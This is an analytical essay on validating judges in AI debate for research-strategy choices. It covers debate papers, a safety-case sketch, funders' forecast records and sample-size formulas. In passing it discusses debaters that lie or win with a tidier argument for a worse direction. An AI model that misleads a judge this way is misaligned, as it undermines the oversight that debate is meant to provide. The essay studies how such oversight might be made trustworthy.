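# How Many Outcomes Are Needed to Validate Judgment on Research Strategy

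## What would it take to show that a judge of research strategy is skilled?

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions too hard for a person to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, picks one. Researchers have mostly tested debate on questions with known answers, but they hope to use it on questions whose answers nobody knows. Research-strategy decisions, which are choices about which research direction to start, fund, continue or drop, are among the hardest of these.

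Imagine a lab that settles all its research strategy decisions by debate. It has money for one new team, which could either build interpretability tools (software for examining what goes on inside a trained model) or develop a new training method that should make models more honest. One AI system argues for the tools, another argues for the training method, and the judge picks the tools. Two years later, the tools have led to some papers and one other lab uses them, but nobody has tried the training method. It is hard to say whether the judge was right, and the lab would need to answer that question for many decisions before it knew whether the judge was skilled.

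A decision resolves when it turns out clearly right or wrong by a criterion fixed beforehand. The lab could have written down, for instance, that the tools succeed if they find a deliberately planted fault in a test model within eighteen months. The answer also has to come within a useful window, while it can still inform whether to keep trusting the same judge. If the lab replaces its judge model every year, an answer after eighteen months comes too late.

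### How a debate runs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game between two agents. Both see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a judge reads the exchange and decides who won. One agent's win is the other's loss, so training pushes each to win as often as it can. The judge's instructions can be as simple as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing."

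Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would side with Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debaters follow a single line through a huge tree of possible arguments, and if both are strong, whoever wins on that line would probably have won on the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn something about which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

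Debate was meant mainly as a way to train models. After training, an agent can state its answer without debating. The imaginary lab instead holds a debate for every decision, but it needs a competent judge just as much as debate training does.

Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits that came labeled with the right answer, so anyone can compute how often the judge was correct. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. Then two debaters who could see the whole image committed to rival labels, one true and one false, and took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater won on 88.9% of images, or 74.4% when the liar did not have to commit to a label in advance. Later experiments with people and language models have also relied on answer keys.

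The lab's funding decision has no such label. Irving and colleagues remark that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Whether the interpretability tools will work is even harder to debate, because the outcome doesn't exist yet. Debaters can still argue about the odds, but Irving and colleagues also warn that people often find probabilistic arguments difficult to judge.

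Some research can be scored against benchmarks. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, built automated researchers that each try to fix one alignment failure, a kind of unwanted behaviour in a model. Each researcher proposes a method, trains a model for about thirty minutes, checks the model's scores on safety benchmarks and tries again. Across ten failures, the best methods significantly reduced the failure they targeted. But choosing which failures to work on is a research-strategy decision, and we can't tell from benchmark scores whether those ten were the right choice.

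### Judge, debater or whole procedure

Before collecting any outcomes, the lab has to decide whether it wants to validate the judge, a debater, or the whole procedure. For the judge, it would measure how often the judge picks the better direction after reading a debate. For a debater, it should measure the gap between the debater's win rate when defending the better direction and its win rate when defending the worse one. A debater that wins 80% of its debates in both cases is persuasive but doesn't help the judge pick the better direction. For the whole procedure, the lab would compare the final decisions with those it would have made without a debate.

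Good results on one of these do not carry over to the others. As *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out, exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one, so excellent debaters are not evidence that the judge is skilled. A judge who already knew the answer also makes the procedure look good, so *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) takes account of what judges believed before the debate. Human judges improved after debate. Among the AI judges, one model's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% while another's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the fall could be due to chance. A lab that had validated debate with one judge model would therefore know little about how well it works with another.

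Testing the whole procedure also requires more outcomes. Suppose the lab's head of research, working alone, would have reached the same verdict as the debate on eight of ten decisions. Then only the other two help show whether the debate made the decisions more accurate, even if all ten outcomes are known.

In their original proposal, Irving and colleagues expected people to differ in judging ability and suggested giving more weight to better judges, if they could be identified. They thought one might do this by comparing a judge with a majority vote, or by using independent tests such as measures of open-mindedness. Neither method checks a judge's verdicts against what later happened.

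### Skill and luck as hypotheses

Suppose ten of the lab's decisions have resolved and the judge was right on eight. The judge's true accuracy is the share it would get right over a very long run of similar decisions, which nobody can observe directly. One hypothesis is that the judge was lucky and its true accuracy is the same as guessing, which is 50% if either option is equally likely to be the better one. The other is that the judge is skilled, with a true accuracy of, say, 70%. Its edge, the amount by which its true accuracy exceeds that of guessing, would then be 20 percentage points.

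A judge can score well above 50% without any skill. If four in five new research directions fail, a judge that always predicts failure is right 80% of the time. The lab therefore has to know the base rate (how often events of a given kind happen) and measure a judge's edge over the score that such a blind rule would get.

Suppose the lab sets a pass mark of at least eight correct out of ten two-way decisions. The false-positive rate, which is the chance that an unskilled judge passes, is 5.5% for a judge who flips a coin. Power, which is the chance that the test detects skill of a given size, is only 38% for a judge with a true accuracy of 70%. Raising the pass mark to nine lowers the false-positive rate to 1.1%, but it also lowers power to 15%. The lab needs more resolved decisions to reduce both kinds of error, because with only ten it can reduce one only by increasing the other.

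The false-positive rate is the chance that an unskilled judge passes. The chance that a judge who passed is unskilled also depends on how common skill is. Suppose the lab tests 100 judges, of whom ten have a true accuracy of 70% and ninety are right half the time by chance. With the pass mark at eight, about four skilled judges and about five unskilled ones would pass. More than half of the judges who passed would be unskilled, even though the false-positive rate is only about one in eighteen.

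If the judge states how likely each project is to succeed, instead of only picking sides, the lab can also measure its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. When a calibrated judge gives a 70% chance to each of ten projects, about seven succeed. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the projects that succeed than to the ones that fail, for example 90% on average to the successes and 30% to the failures. A judge can be calibrated without discriminating. If 60% of all projects succeed, a judge that answers "60%" every time is perfectly calibrated but cannot help the lab tell good projects from bad ones.

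The Brier score measures both. It is the average squared difference, across questions, between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the project succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. If twelve of twenty projects succeed, a judge that always answers 60% scores 0.24. A second judge gives 90% to ten of the projects, of which nine succeed, and 30% to the other ten, of which three succeed. This judge is equally well calibrated but scores 0.15.

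Debate researchers have looked at judges' probabilities as well as their verdicts. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes human experiments that again used questions whose answers the experimenters knew. Judges were more accurate and better calibrated after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

### What the existing case for debate covers

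The most detailed argument for relying on debate comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outlined a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their case has four parts: that the AI system has learned to play the debate game well, that playing well means being mostly honest, that the system stays honest in use because its training continues, and that the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. They do not think anyone could make this argument convincingly with the techniques of 2025.

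The setting is an AI company that uses the system for its own research and development. The questions are conceptual or empirical, such as how a program that operates a computer should store its working context. Buhl and colleagues expect such tasks to take 5 to 15 days of human labour, not counting computing time, and they exclude questions that involve value judgements. The imaginary lab's decision fits this description poorly, because a new team works for years and the choice between tools and training method is only partly empirical. It depends on whether they will work, but also on how much the lab values understanding its models compared with improving them soon.

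The sketch touches on research strategy only in passing. The company runs two copies of the system. One is an agent that does research inside a sealed-off datacentre. The other, the "oracle", cannot run code and helps developers brainstorm, prioritise and design research directions. The detailed argument covers only the agent. Buhl and colleagues call for a separate argument for the oracle. They expect its first three parts to stay nearly the same and the last to change, because an oracle does harm through persuasion, misleading advice and people relying on it too much.

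That seems optimistic for strategy questions, for a reason included in their own list of objections. Debate works by breaking a claim into steps that a judge can check, but some truths may be accessible only through intuition built from seeing many cases. They name AI research as a field where "research taste and plans may be hard to defend deductively". If an experienced researcher cannot explain why a direction looks promising, an honest debater may not be able to either, and may lose to a tidier argument for a worse one. UK AISI's blog version of the sketch lists as an open problem whether many questions in the domain will be like this.

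The authors' proposed evidence for the judge has a similar gap. They would hold trial debates and, in fields like mathematics, compare the judge's decisions with the truth, but they grant that a good result there may not carry over to fields where nobody can check. In those fields, they would test whether judgements look roughly reasonable and whether judges show known biases. They worry only about systematic errors, since random ones should average out over a long course of training. A lab with ten big funding decisions has too few to average over, so random errors hurt it too.

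Work from 2026 has extended the theory and narrowed some of the claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether debate gives a weaker judge a more accurate signal in domains where answers are verifiable, and explicitly leaves the full safety case untested. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, come closer to open-ended research, with a running example in which an AI agent carries out a social science project. Alice defends the work by breaking a claim into sub-claims. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in them or picks one to dispute further. Suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice reports that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she has misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can pick a paper at random from her two thirds and have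 at least a one in four chance of catching her. If she instead reports 50 papers out of 99, the rules make her lose, because a single misreported paper would overturn the result and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

A close choice between two good research directions is probably more like 50 out of 99, where a slight change to one estimate flips the answer. Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for both debaters when a stable breakdown exists, but they take the human judgement at the bottom of the debate as given, so their theorem cannot help a lab that doubts its judge.

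*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same institute and shares three of its four authors with the safety case sketch, describes "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues count steering a body of research and allocating resources between directions among the important ones. Debate may fail on such tasks, they argue, because some of the sub-questions will themselves need judgements that experts disagree about, and because existing protocols have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. For example, ten arguments for the interpretability tools provide much less support than ten independent ones if they all assume the same theory of how models work. Breaking the question up still helps if each piece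 is easier to judge than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues consider it an open question how far that holds for this kind of research.

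## How many research-strategy decisions resolve, and how soon?

The lab can only check the judge against decisions that have resolved. No AI company appears to publish how many of its research-strategy decisions resolve. The closest records come from philanthropic funders, who also choose which projects to back, and from forecasting tournaments that include questions about AI. In three of the four records below, fewer than a third of the predictions had a known result at the time of the count.

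### From prediction to result

Many decisions can never resolve because nobody wrote down what they expected. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that directs donations mainly to global health programs, now compares the results of some of its past grants with what it expected. In GiveWell's 2026 webinar *Looking Back to Give Better*, its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, called this kind of systematic check "extremely rare" among funders.

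Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, is another exception. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, it began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016. Staff who recommend a grant can choose to add predictions to their write-up, such as a 70% chance that the grantee reaches some milestone within a year.

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that Open Philanthropy staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Just over half, 1,448, were not yet due. Another 57 had no end date, so nobody could ever mark them false. The other 1,345 were ready to score. Staff had not yet scored 487 of these, mainly because Open Philanthropy waits until a grant comes up for renewal. They had marked another 115 "not assessed" because the predictions were too vague, would have taken too long to check, or depended on a condition that was never met. They had scored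 the remaining 743, marking 382 true and 361 false. After six years, Open Philanthropy had results for 26% of all its predictions and 55% of those that were due.

Those results come from far fewer decisions. Each write-up contained three to eight predictions, so the 743 results probably cover roughly 90 to 250 grants.

GiveWell was also recording forecasts by 2017, although it had not yet decided how often to revisit them (GiveWell 2017). It gathered them into a database in 2023. According to GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants*, 198 (30%) of the 660 forecasts it had made about its grants between 2021 and 2023 had results. Some of the others had come due before GiveWell had done the analysis needed to grade them. For instance, when it funded chlorine dispensers for drinking water in January 2022, it gave a 60% chance that its cost-effectiveness estimate for the program would reach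 a certain level by April 2023. By then, it had too little new data to update the estimate.

Specialists write the questions in forecasting tournaments to be gradable, but many of these also take years to resolve. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress from the forecasting website Metaculus, with horizons from six months to more than six years. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 had resolved unambiguously (Prieto, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, 2023). A smaller share of the questions has resolved in a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, because more of them were about the distant future. About three years later, 38 of the 172 had known outcomes, and the next batch will not resolve until 2030 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*).

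None of the first three organisations seems to have published a newer count, although GiveWell planned to repeat its analysis every year and Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still make predictions.

### Forecasts that nobody can grade

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, checked the accuracy of old forecasts and found many of them impossible to grade. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it gave no accuracy threshold for "reliable". Another from the same year predicted a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. In contrast, anyone can grade a 1972 forecast that the concentration of carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000.

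Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. The researchers who tried to grade it found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range forecasting studies ever went back to check the forecasts.

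The imaginary lab could avoid some of these problems by using precise criteria like its planted-fault test, but it mostly cares about a vaguer claim, that the tools will make models safer. Muehlhauser had the same difficulty at Open Philanthropy, where most forecasting questions were imprecise because the factors that mattered most to a grant were impossible or far too laborious to state precisely.

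If most questions were imprecise in 2019, it is surprising that staff had given up on only 115 (13%) of the predictions they had processed by 2022. Perhaps the questions got better, or perhaps staff marked vague predictions true or false anyway. The person who made a prediction usually scored it too, because they were the one in touch with the grantee, and Prieto warns that staff may have resolved ambiguous cases in their own favour. Prieto adds in workshop slides, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), that there is "plenty of room for gaming (even if subconsciously)" when people both choose and score their own predictions. Mistaken grades also make each result less informative.

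Outside graders would help, but Prieto doubts they could do the job easily. They would need access to confidential information and a lot of background knowledge, and grantees might resent their questions. An AI lab would have at least as much trouble letting outsiders read its research plans.

A vague prediction can still be scored if someone named in advance rules on the outcome, though Muehlhauser thinks this is often too burdensome. Open Philanthropy did something similar when it predicted a 75% chance that a trusted expert would consider a grantee's work "very good" after two years. A lab that graded its debate judge this way would learn how often the judge agreed with the expert, but it would still have to find out how good the expert's judgment is.

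### Milestones and verdicts

Most of these predictions also have little to do with whether the funder made the right choice. A sample entry in Prieto's slides gives an 80% chance that the Global Priorities Institute, an academic research centre, will hire at least two postdocs by July 2022, but the institute could do that and still produce nothing useful. Other predictions concerned whether a grantee would have staff in two more European countries, or whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

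The chlorine dispensers show that a project can meet a milestone even when the decision to fund it turns out badly. The grantee installed about as many dispensers as GiveWell had expected, so a forecast about installation would have been correct. But only about a third as many people used them as GiveWell had estimated, and GiveWell decided not to renew the funding. The grantee's monitoring had suggested much higher use. GiveWell only became suspicious because it happened to be paying for a separate study in some of the same areas of Kenya. Without that study, it might well have graded the decision as a success.

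The Metaculus questions probably resolved more often because so many were about numbers that someone already publishes, such as benchmark scores, counts of new papers and the market value of technology companies. Prieto was unsure how some of these related to AI progress. For example, some questions used a ranking of supercomputers, most of which run numerical simulations instead of training AI systems.

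So a lab could build up a long record of correct milestone predictions and still not know whether its judge picks good directions. Prieto similarly argues that good foresight does not guarantee good grant decisions, because an event's likelihood has no bearing on its importance. Prieto also wonders whether staff should make fewer predictions about individual grants and more about broad strategy. Strategy predictions would be more relevant to the lab's problem, but slower to resolve and harder to word.

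### The direction nobody pursued

The lab sees only the outcome of the direction it pursued, which doesn't show whether the judge chose the better one. Even if the interpretability tools meet every criterion the lab wrote down, the rejected training method might have worked even better, in which case the judge was wrong. And if the tools fail, the judge may still have been right, because the training method might have failed too.

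Funders' records have the same gap. Open Philanthropy logs predictions after it has approved a grant, and staff don't assess a prediction if the grant never happens. No one could tell from the database if Open Philanthropy had mistakenly turned down an excellent project.

GiveWell has tried to estimate what would have happened without its money. The written recap of GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* describes $13 million in grants between 2016 and 2022 that paid for advice to the Tanzanian government on treating children with pneumonia. The share of health facilities stocking the right antibiotic rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government already wanted to increase supply, so it might have managed this alone. GiveWell found that the availability of other medicines, which the advisers had not worked on, also rose but more slowly, which suggests the advice helped. Adam Salisbury,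 who led the review, said it can be very hard to reach a confident conclusion even after careful thought.

GiveWell got a clearer answer for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo. Provinces held their net campaigns at different times, so researchers could compare children born just before a campaign with children born just after. The nets reduced child deaths by about 25%, close to what GiveWell had predicted. This comparison worked because the same program reached many children in many places. A lab usually chooses between two research directions only once, and has no similar cases to compare.

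A lab could fund both directions in some cases. Another lab might also pursue the rejected one, but outsiders are more likely to pick up rejected ideas that look promising, so those cases would not be typical. Seeing both results often doesn't show which direction was the better choice. If each direction has a 20% chance of success, independently of the other, both fail 64% of the time and both succeed 4% of the time. Only the other 32% of decisions would have a clear winner, even if the lab funded both directions every time.

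### How long a verdict takes

GiveWell's reviews of past grants, which it calls lookbacks, test a grant decision more directly than milestones do, because they compare the good a grant did with the good GiveWell expected. According to GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks*, these reviews usually come two to three years after the grant, but the delay can be longer. GiveWell made its first large grant for childhood vaccination incentives in Nigeria in 2020 and published the lookback in July 2025. It reviewed the dispensers about four years after funding them.

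The verdicts were often far from the original estimates. GiveWell now thinks the vaccination grant prevented about 7,900 deaths, compared with the 4,300 it had expected. It lowered its estimate for a grant to give vitamin A to young children in Nigeria from 2,200 deaths prevented to 450. These new estimates can also change. Twelve days after publishing the vaccination lookback, GiveWell found a mistake and raised its estimate of the deaths prevented by all its funding for that program from about 27,000 to about 45,000.

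Lookbacks also cover only a small part of what GiveWell funds. GiveWell approved 131 grants in the year to January 2026 alone.

Some machine-learning results come much faster, such as those from the half-hour training runs of Anthropic's automated researchers. Questions about the field as a whole can resolve within a year. For example, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* grades a survey in which people forecast AI progress over the year ahead. But most fast results settle questions within a research direction, such as which version of a training method works best. It takes longer to learn whether the lab should have worked on training methods at all, because that may depend on whether the results hold up in later models and whether anyone uses them.

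### How long the judge stays in use

A lab that uses an AI model to judge research strategy may replace the model before the outcome of a decision is known. Anthropic released five versions of Claude Opus between February and September 2026, six to ten weeks apart. (The dates follow from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which sets each model's earliest retirement date at one year after its release.) Anthropic's Fable line began in June and had new versions in September and November. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

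Companies keep older models available for a limited time, after which a lab may not be able to use the same judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and will retire it in January 2027, about fourteen months later. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, six months after its release, but developers can use it until December 11, 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" as a drawback of retiring them.

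A lab can avoid the forced retirement of its judge by using its own model or one with downloadable weights. It would still have to choose between an old judge with a known record and a more capable one with no record. In a year with five new versions of Opus, keeping the old judge could mean giving up considerable capability.

It is unclear how much of the record carries over to a new model. The new model may come from the same company, work under the same debate rules and simply be better at judging, which gives some reason to expect similar behaviour. But the AI judges described earlier did not all respond to debate in the same way.

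Both companies advise customers to test a replacement before they switch. For a strategy judge, the lab could rerun old debates with the new model and count how often its verdicts differ from the old model's. Suppose the old judge was right on seven of ten resolved decisions between two options, and the new one gives the same verdict on nine of the ten. The new judge would then have been right on six or eight. This test works only if the new model did not learn the outcomes in training, and it is little help in predicting accuracy on new decisions where the models would disagree more often.

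A human judge's record stays useful for longer because the judge isn't replaced every few months. But the debaters are, and a person who judged weak debaters well may do worse with more persuasive ones, which the old record would not show.

### Will faster research help?

A simple formula gives the number of results a lab can expect for one judge before it switches to another:

resolved decisions = decisions per month × (months in use − months to a result) × share graded

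The subtraction excludes decisions made too late in the judge's time in use to resolve before it ends. If the judge is in use for fourteen months and results take twelve, only decisions from the first two months count.

Suppose the lab makes one research-strategy decision a month and grades 55% of those that come due, the share Open Philanthropy graded. The table compares keeping the same judge for fourteen months, about as long as Opus 4.5 will have been available, with replacing it every two months, roughly the average gap between new Opus versions in 2026.

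| Time to a result | Judge kept for 14 months | Judge replaced every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 months | 6.1 | 0 |
| 12 months | 1.1 | 0 |
| 18 months | 0 | 0 |

The lab could improve on this by grading promptly. Open Philanthropy marked 87% of the predictions it had processed as true or false, and at that rate the best case in the table would rise from 7.2 to 11.3. But these numbers are generous, because a graded milestone is counted as a verdict on the decision even though it doesn't show how the rejected option would have turned out.

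AI could help resolve decisions sooner by helping to write clearer criteria and doing some of the grading. GiveWell used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in its analysis of the net campaigns. Alex Cohen, who leads the team responsible for GiveWell's first lookbacks, said this made the work more feasible, though staff still had to check a lot of it. The biggest gain might come from cheaper research. If AI systems can explore a direction in two weeks for little money, the lab can try both options and see how the one it would have rejected turns out.

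Some delays would not shrink, however. Suppose a result takes twenty-four months, with twelve spent on experiments and twelve spent waiting to see whether other labs adopt the method. Making the experiments ten times faster would only reduce the total to a little over thirteen months.

Faster research may also produce new judges faster. If AI doubles the number of decisions a month and halves both the time to a result and the time before the lab replaces its judge, the formula gives the same number of resolved decisions per judge as before, because the lab gets twice as many results each year but spreads them over twice as many judges. It gets more evidence about each judge only if research speeds up more than model replacement does, or if it can show that a record carries over from one model to the next.

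## How many resolved decisions separate a skilled judge from a lucky one?

Even with prompt grading, the imaginary lab would get only about eleven resolved decisions from a judge before replacing it. It would need about 153 to show that a judge with a true accuracy of 60% is not just guessing, and about 15 for a judge with a true accuracy of 80%. These numbers hold only if outcomes are independent and grading has no mistakes, so the real requirements are higher.

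### Deriving the number of decisions

Suppose the lab has n resolved decisions, each between two options that are equally likely to be the better one. A judge who guesses will be right on about half of them. The share of correct guesses has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 0.5/√n. With 100 decisions this is 5 percentage points, so a guessing judge will often be right on 45 or 55 of them. For a judge with true accuracy p, the share averages p and has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p))/√n. Unless n is very small, both shares roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve).

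The lab wants a pass mark that few guessing judges reach and most skilled judges do. Suppose it accepts a false-positive rate of 5% and wants power of 80%, which are both conventional choices. Only 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above its average, so the pass mark has to be that far above 50%. And 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its average, so the pass mark has to be that far below p. Both are true when

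0.5 + 1.645 × 0.5/√n = p − 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))/√n

Solving for n gives

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

*Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the US standards agency NIST, gives the same formula for checking whether a factory's share of defective products has changed.

For a true accuracy of 60%, the numerator is 0.8225 + 0.4115 = 1.234. Dividing by the edge of 0.1 gives 12.34, and squaring that gives 152.3, so the lab needs 153 decisions. The pass mark is about 87 correct.

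The test is one-sided, because the lab only wants to know whether the judge is better than guessing. If it also wanted to detect a judge who is worse than guessing, it would need 194 decisions. If it kept the one-sided test but wanted a false-positive rate of 1% and power of 90%, perhaps because skilled judges are rare, it would need 321.

The formula slightly underestimates the number of decisions needed in small samples because it treats the number of correct verdicts as continuous. Exact calculations give 158 decisions for a 60% judge and 18 for an 80% judge. For a 70% judge, the formula's answer of 37 is enough, but 38 is not. With 37 decisions, the pass mark is 24 and the power is 81%. With 38, the lab has to raise the pass mark to 25 to keep the false-positive rate under 5%, and the power drops to 77%. NIST's simple correction adds one divided by the edge, which raises the formula's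 answer for a 60% judge from 153 to 163, slightly more than the exact 158.

### The lab's timetable

Suppose the lab grows and makes 40 research-strategy decisions a year, ten of which become usable, meaning they resolve and somebody grades them. That is about the same share as at Open Philanthropy.

| True accuracy | Edge (percentage points) | Resolved decisions needed | Years at ten a year |
|---|---|---|---|
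| 55% | 5 | 616 | 62 |
| 60% | 10 | 153 | 15 |
| 70% | 20 | 37 | 4 |
| 80% | 30 | 15 | 1.5 |

The lab would also have to wait for the last few decisions to resolve. Halving the judge's edge roughly quadruples the number of decisions needed, because the formula divides by the edge and then squares the result. So a small overestimate of the judge's skill can leave a test with too few decisions. A lab that plans for 37 decisions because it expects the judge to be right 70% of the time would probably fail to detect the skill of a judge who is right 60% of the time.

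In a single year with ten usable decisions, a judge must get at least nine right to keep the lab's false-positive rate under 5%. A judge would need a true accuracy of about 92% to do that in four years out of five. I doubt anyone expects that accuracy on research strategy, so a one-year test would usually fail skilled judges.

Researchers who work with answer keys face the same sample-size problem, but they can collect more data. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculates that a benchmark needs about 1,000 questions to reliably detect a 3-point difference between two AI models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, which is unlikely to be luck. When the experimenters instead asked about a related claim after the debate, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which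 could easily be chance. They could find out by recruiting more people, whereas the lab would have to wait for more outcomes.

All of this assumes that the judge's edge is the same however long a decision takes to resolve, though it may shrink for slower ones. It also assumes that the lab fixes the number of decisions in advance and ignores anything it already knew about the judge. Methods that relax these last two assumptions sometimes need fewer outcomes.

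### Judges who state probabilities

A judge who gives probabilities provides more information than one who only picks sides, but whether the lab then needs fewer decisions depends on how much the probabilities vary.

Suppose a judge always gives its pick a 60% chance of being right, and is right 60% of the time. The lab wants to know whether this judge gets a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25 on every decision. The judge scores 0.16 when right and 0.36 when wrong, so it gains 0.09 on the constant forecast with each right pick and loses 0.11 with each wrong one. It breaks even at 55% accuracy, so its true accuracy is only 5 points above break-even, though 10 points above guessing.

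On average, the judge's advantage is 0.01 per decision, with a standard deviation of about 0.098. The sample size for an average advantage like this is

n = [(1.645 + 0.84) × standard deviation / average advantage]²

which comes to about 594 decisions, or 59 years for the lab. Miller uses a formula of the same form to compare AI models.

The same judge needed only 153 decisions in the earlier test because it is easier to show that a judge's verdicts are right more often than a coin flip. The Brier comparison tests whether the judge's probabilities are better than having no forecast at all. A judge who flips a coin and claims 60% confidence every time would score 0.26 on average, which is worse than the constant forecast.

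When a judge's probabilities do vary, the Brier score can be a more efficient test than counting correct answers. The calibrated judge described earlier gave 90% to half of the projects and 30% to the other half, and 60% of all projects succeeded. To show that this judge beats a constant forecast of 60%, the lab would need about 42 projects using Brier scores, but about 76 if it reduced each forecast to "success" or "failure" and counted correct answers. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, calls counting successes "an extremely inefficient procedure" for comparing forecasters.

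### Do simulated forecasters behave this way?

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025), a paper on forecasting tournaments, compares an imaginary "savant" who knows the true probability of every event with a rival whose forecasts are always 10 percentage points off. If the true probabilities are near 50%, the rival still gets the better score 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400. Passing a test with a 5% false-positive rate is harder than getting the better score. For this pair, the test needs about 620 questions to have 80% power, close to the 594 for the judge who always says 60%.

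MacKay also gives a formula for the average and spread of the difference between two forecasters' Brier scores. For forecasts of 60% and 50% and a true probability of 60%, it gives the same average of 0.01 and spread of 0.098. MacKay applies this to a forecasting tournament that a university mathematics department held on the 64 matches of the 2010 football World Cup. A convincing win would have needed a margin of about 0.02. MacKay won by 0.002 and concluded that the winner "had probably got lucky".

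In *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, Bosse, who works for Metaculus, simulated 1,000 events. Their true probabilities were drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and an outcome was then drawn for each. One forecaster knew the true probabilities. The others saw them with random noise, which Bosse added to the log odds so that a shift from 94.5% to 99.5% would count as much bigger than one from 50% to 55%. Bosse scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

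At a noise level of 0.5, forecasts were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, and the noisy forecaster beat the perfect one in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. At a noise level of 1, it won about 8%. The normal approximation behind the lab's formulas gives almost the same answers. For a noise level s, the perfect forecaster's advantage per question averages about s²/12, with a standard deviation of about s/√6. That predicts 24% and 7%. It also implies that the lab would need about 594 questions to detect the smaller of these differences and 148 to detect the larger. (The first number matches the earlier one exactly, but only by coincidence.)

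Other simulations are consistent with this. In Aldous's model of a 100-question tournament, a forecaster whose typical error is 5 points smaller than a rival's has about a 75% chance of getting the better score. Identifying the best forecaster takes more questions when there are many entrants. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) finds that the winning entry in one contest would have needed about 576 matches, or nine 64-match World Cups, to have a 95% chance of winning, even if its probabilities had been exactly right.

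A commenter on Bosse's post asked whether the difference between two forecasters is too small to matter if 100 questions can't separate them. Bosse replied that being consistently off by 10 points does matter, and for the lab that seems right. Over 40 decisions a year, a judge with a 10-point edge makes about four more correct choices than someone flipping a coin. That's worth a lot if each choice commits a team for years, but the lab would need about 15 years to confirm the edge.

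### Comparing two judges on the same decisions

The lab will often want to choose between two judges, or find out whether debate improves on the head of research alone. Suppose one judge has a true accuracy of 70%, the other has 60%, and both rule on the same decisions. As before, only the decisions where exactly one of them is right help show which is better.

If their errors are independent, the better judge alone is right on 28% of decisions (0.7 × 0.4) and the worse judge alone is right on 18% (0.3 × 0.6). Exactly one is therefore right on 46%. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a manual page for a statistics program, gives the sample size for this comparison, which statisticians call McNemar's test:

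n = [(1.645 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)) / g]²

Here d is the share of decisions on which exactly one of the two judges is right, and g is the gap between their accuracies. With d = 0.46 and g = 0.1, the lab needs about 283 decisions.

Two judges who read the same debates will probably make many of the same mistakes. If the better judge is right and the worse one wrong on 15% of decisions, and the reverse is true on 5%, the lab needs about 122 decisions to tell them apart. The gap is still 10 points, but the estimate of it is less noisy. If the judges had ruled on different decisions, the lab would have needed about 281 per judge.

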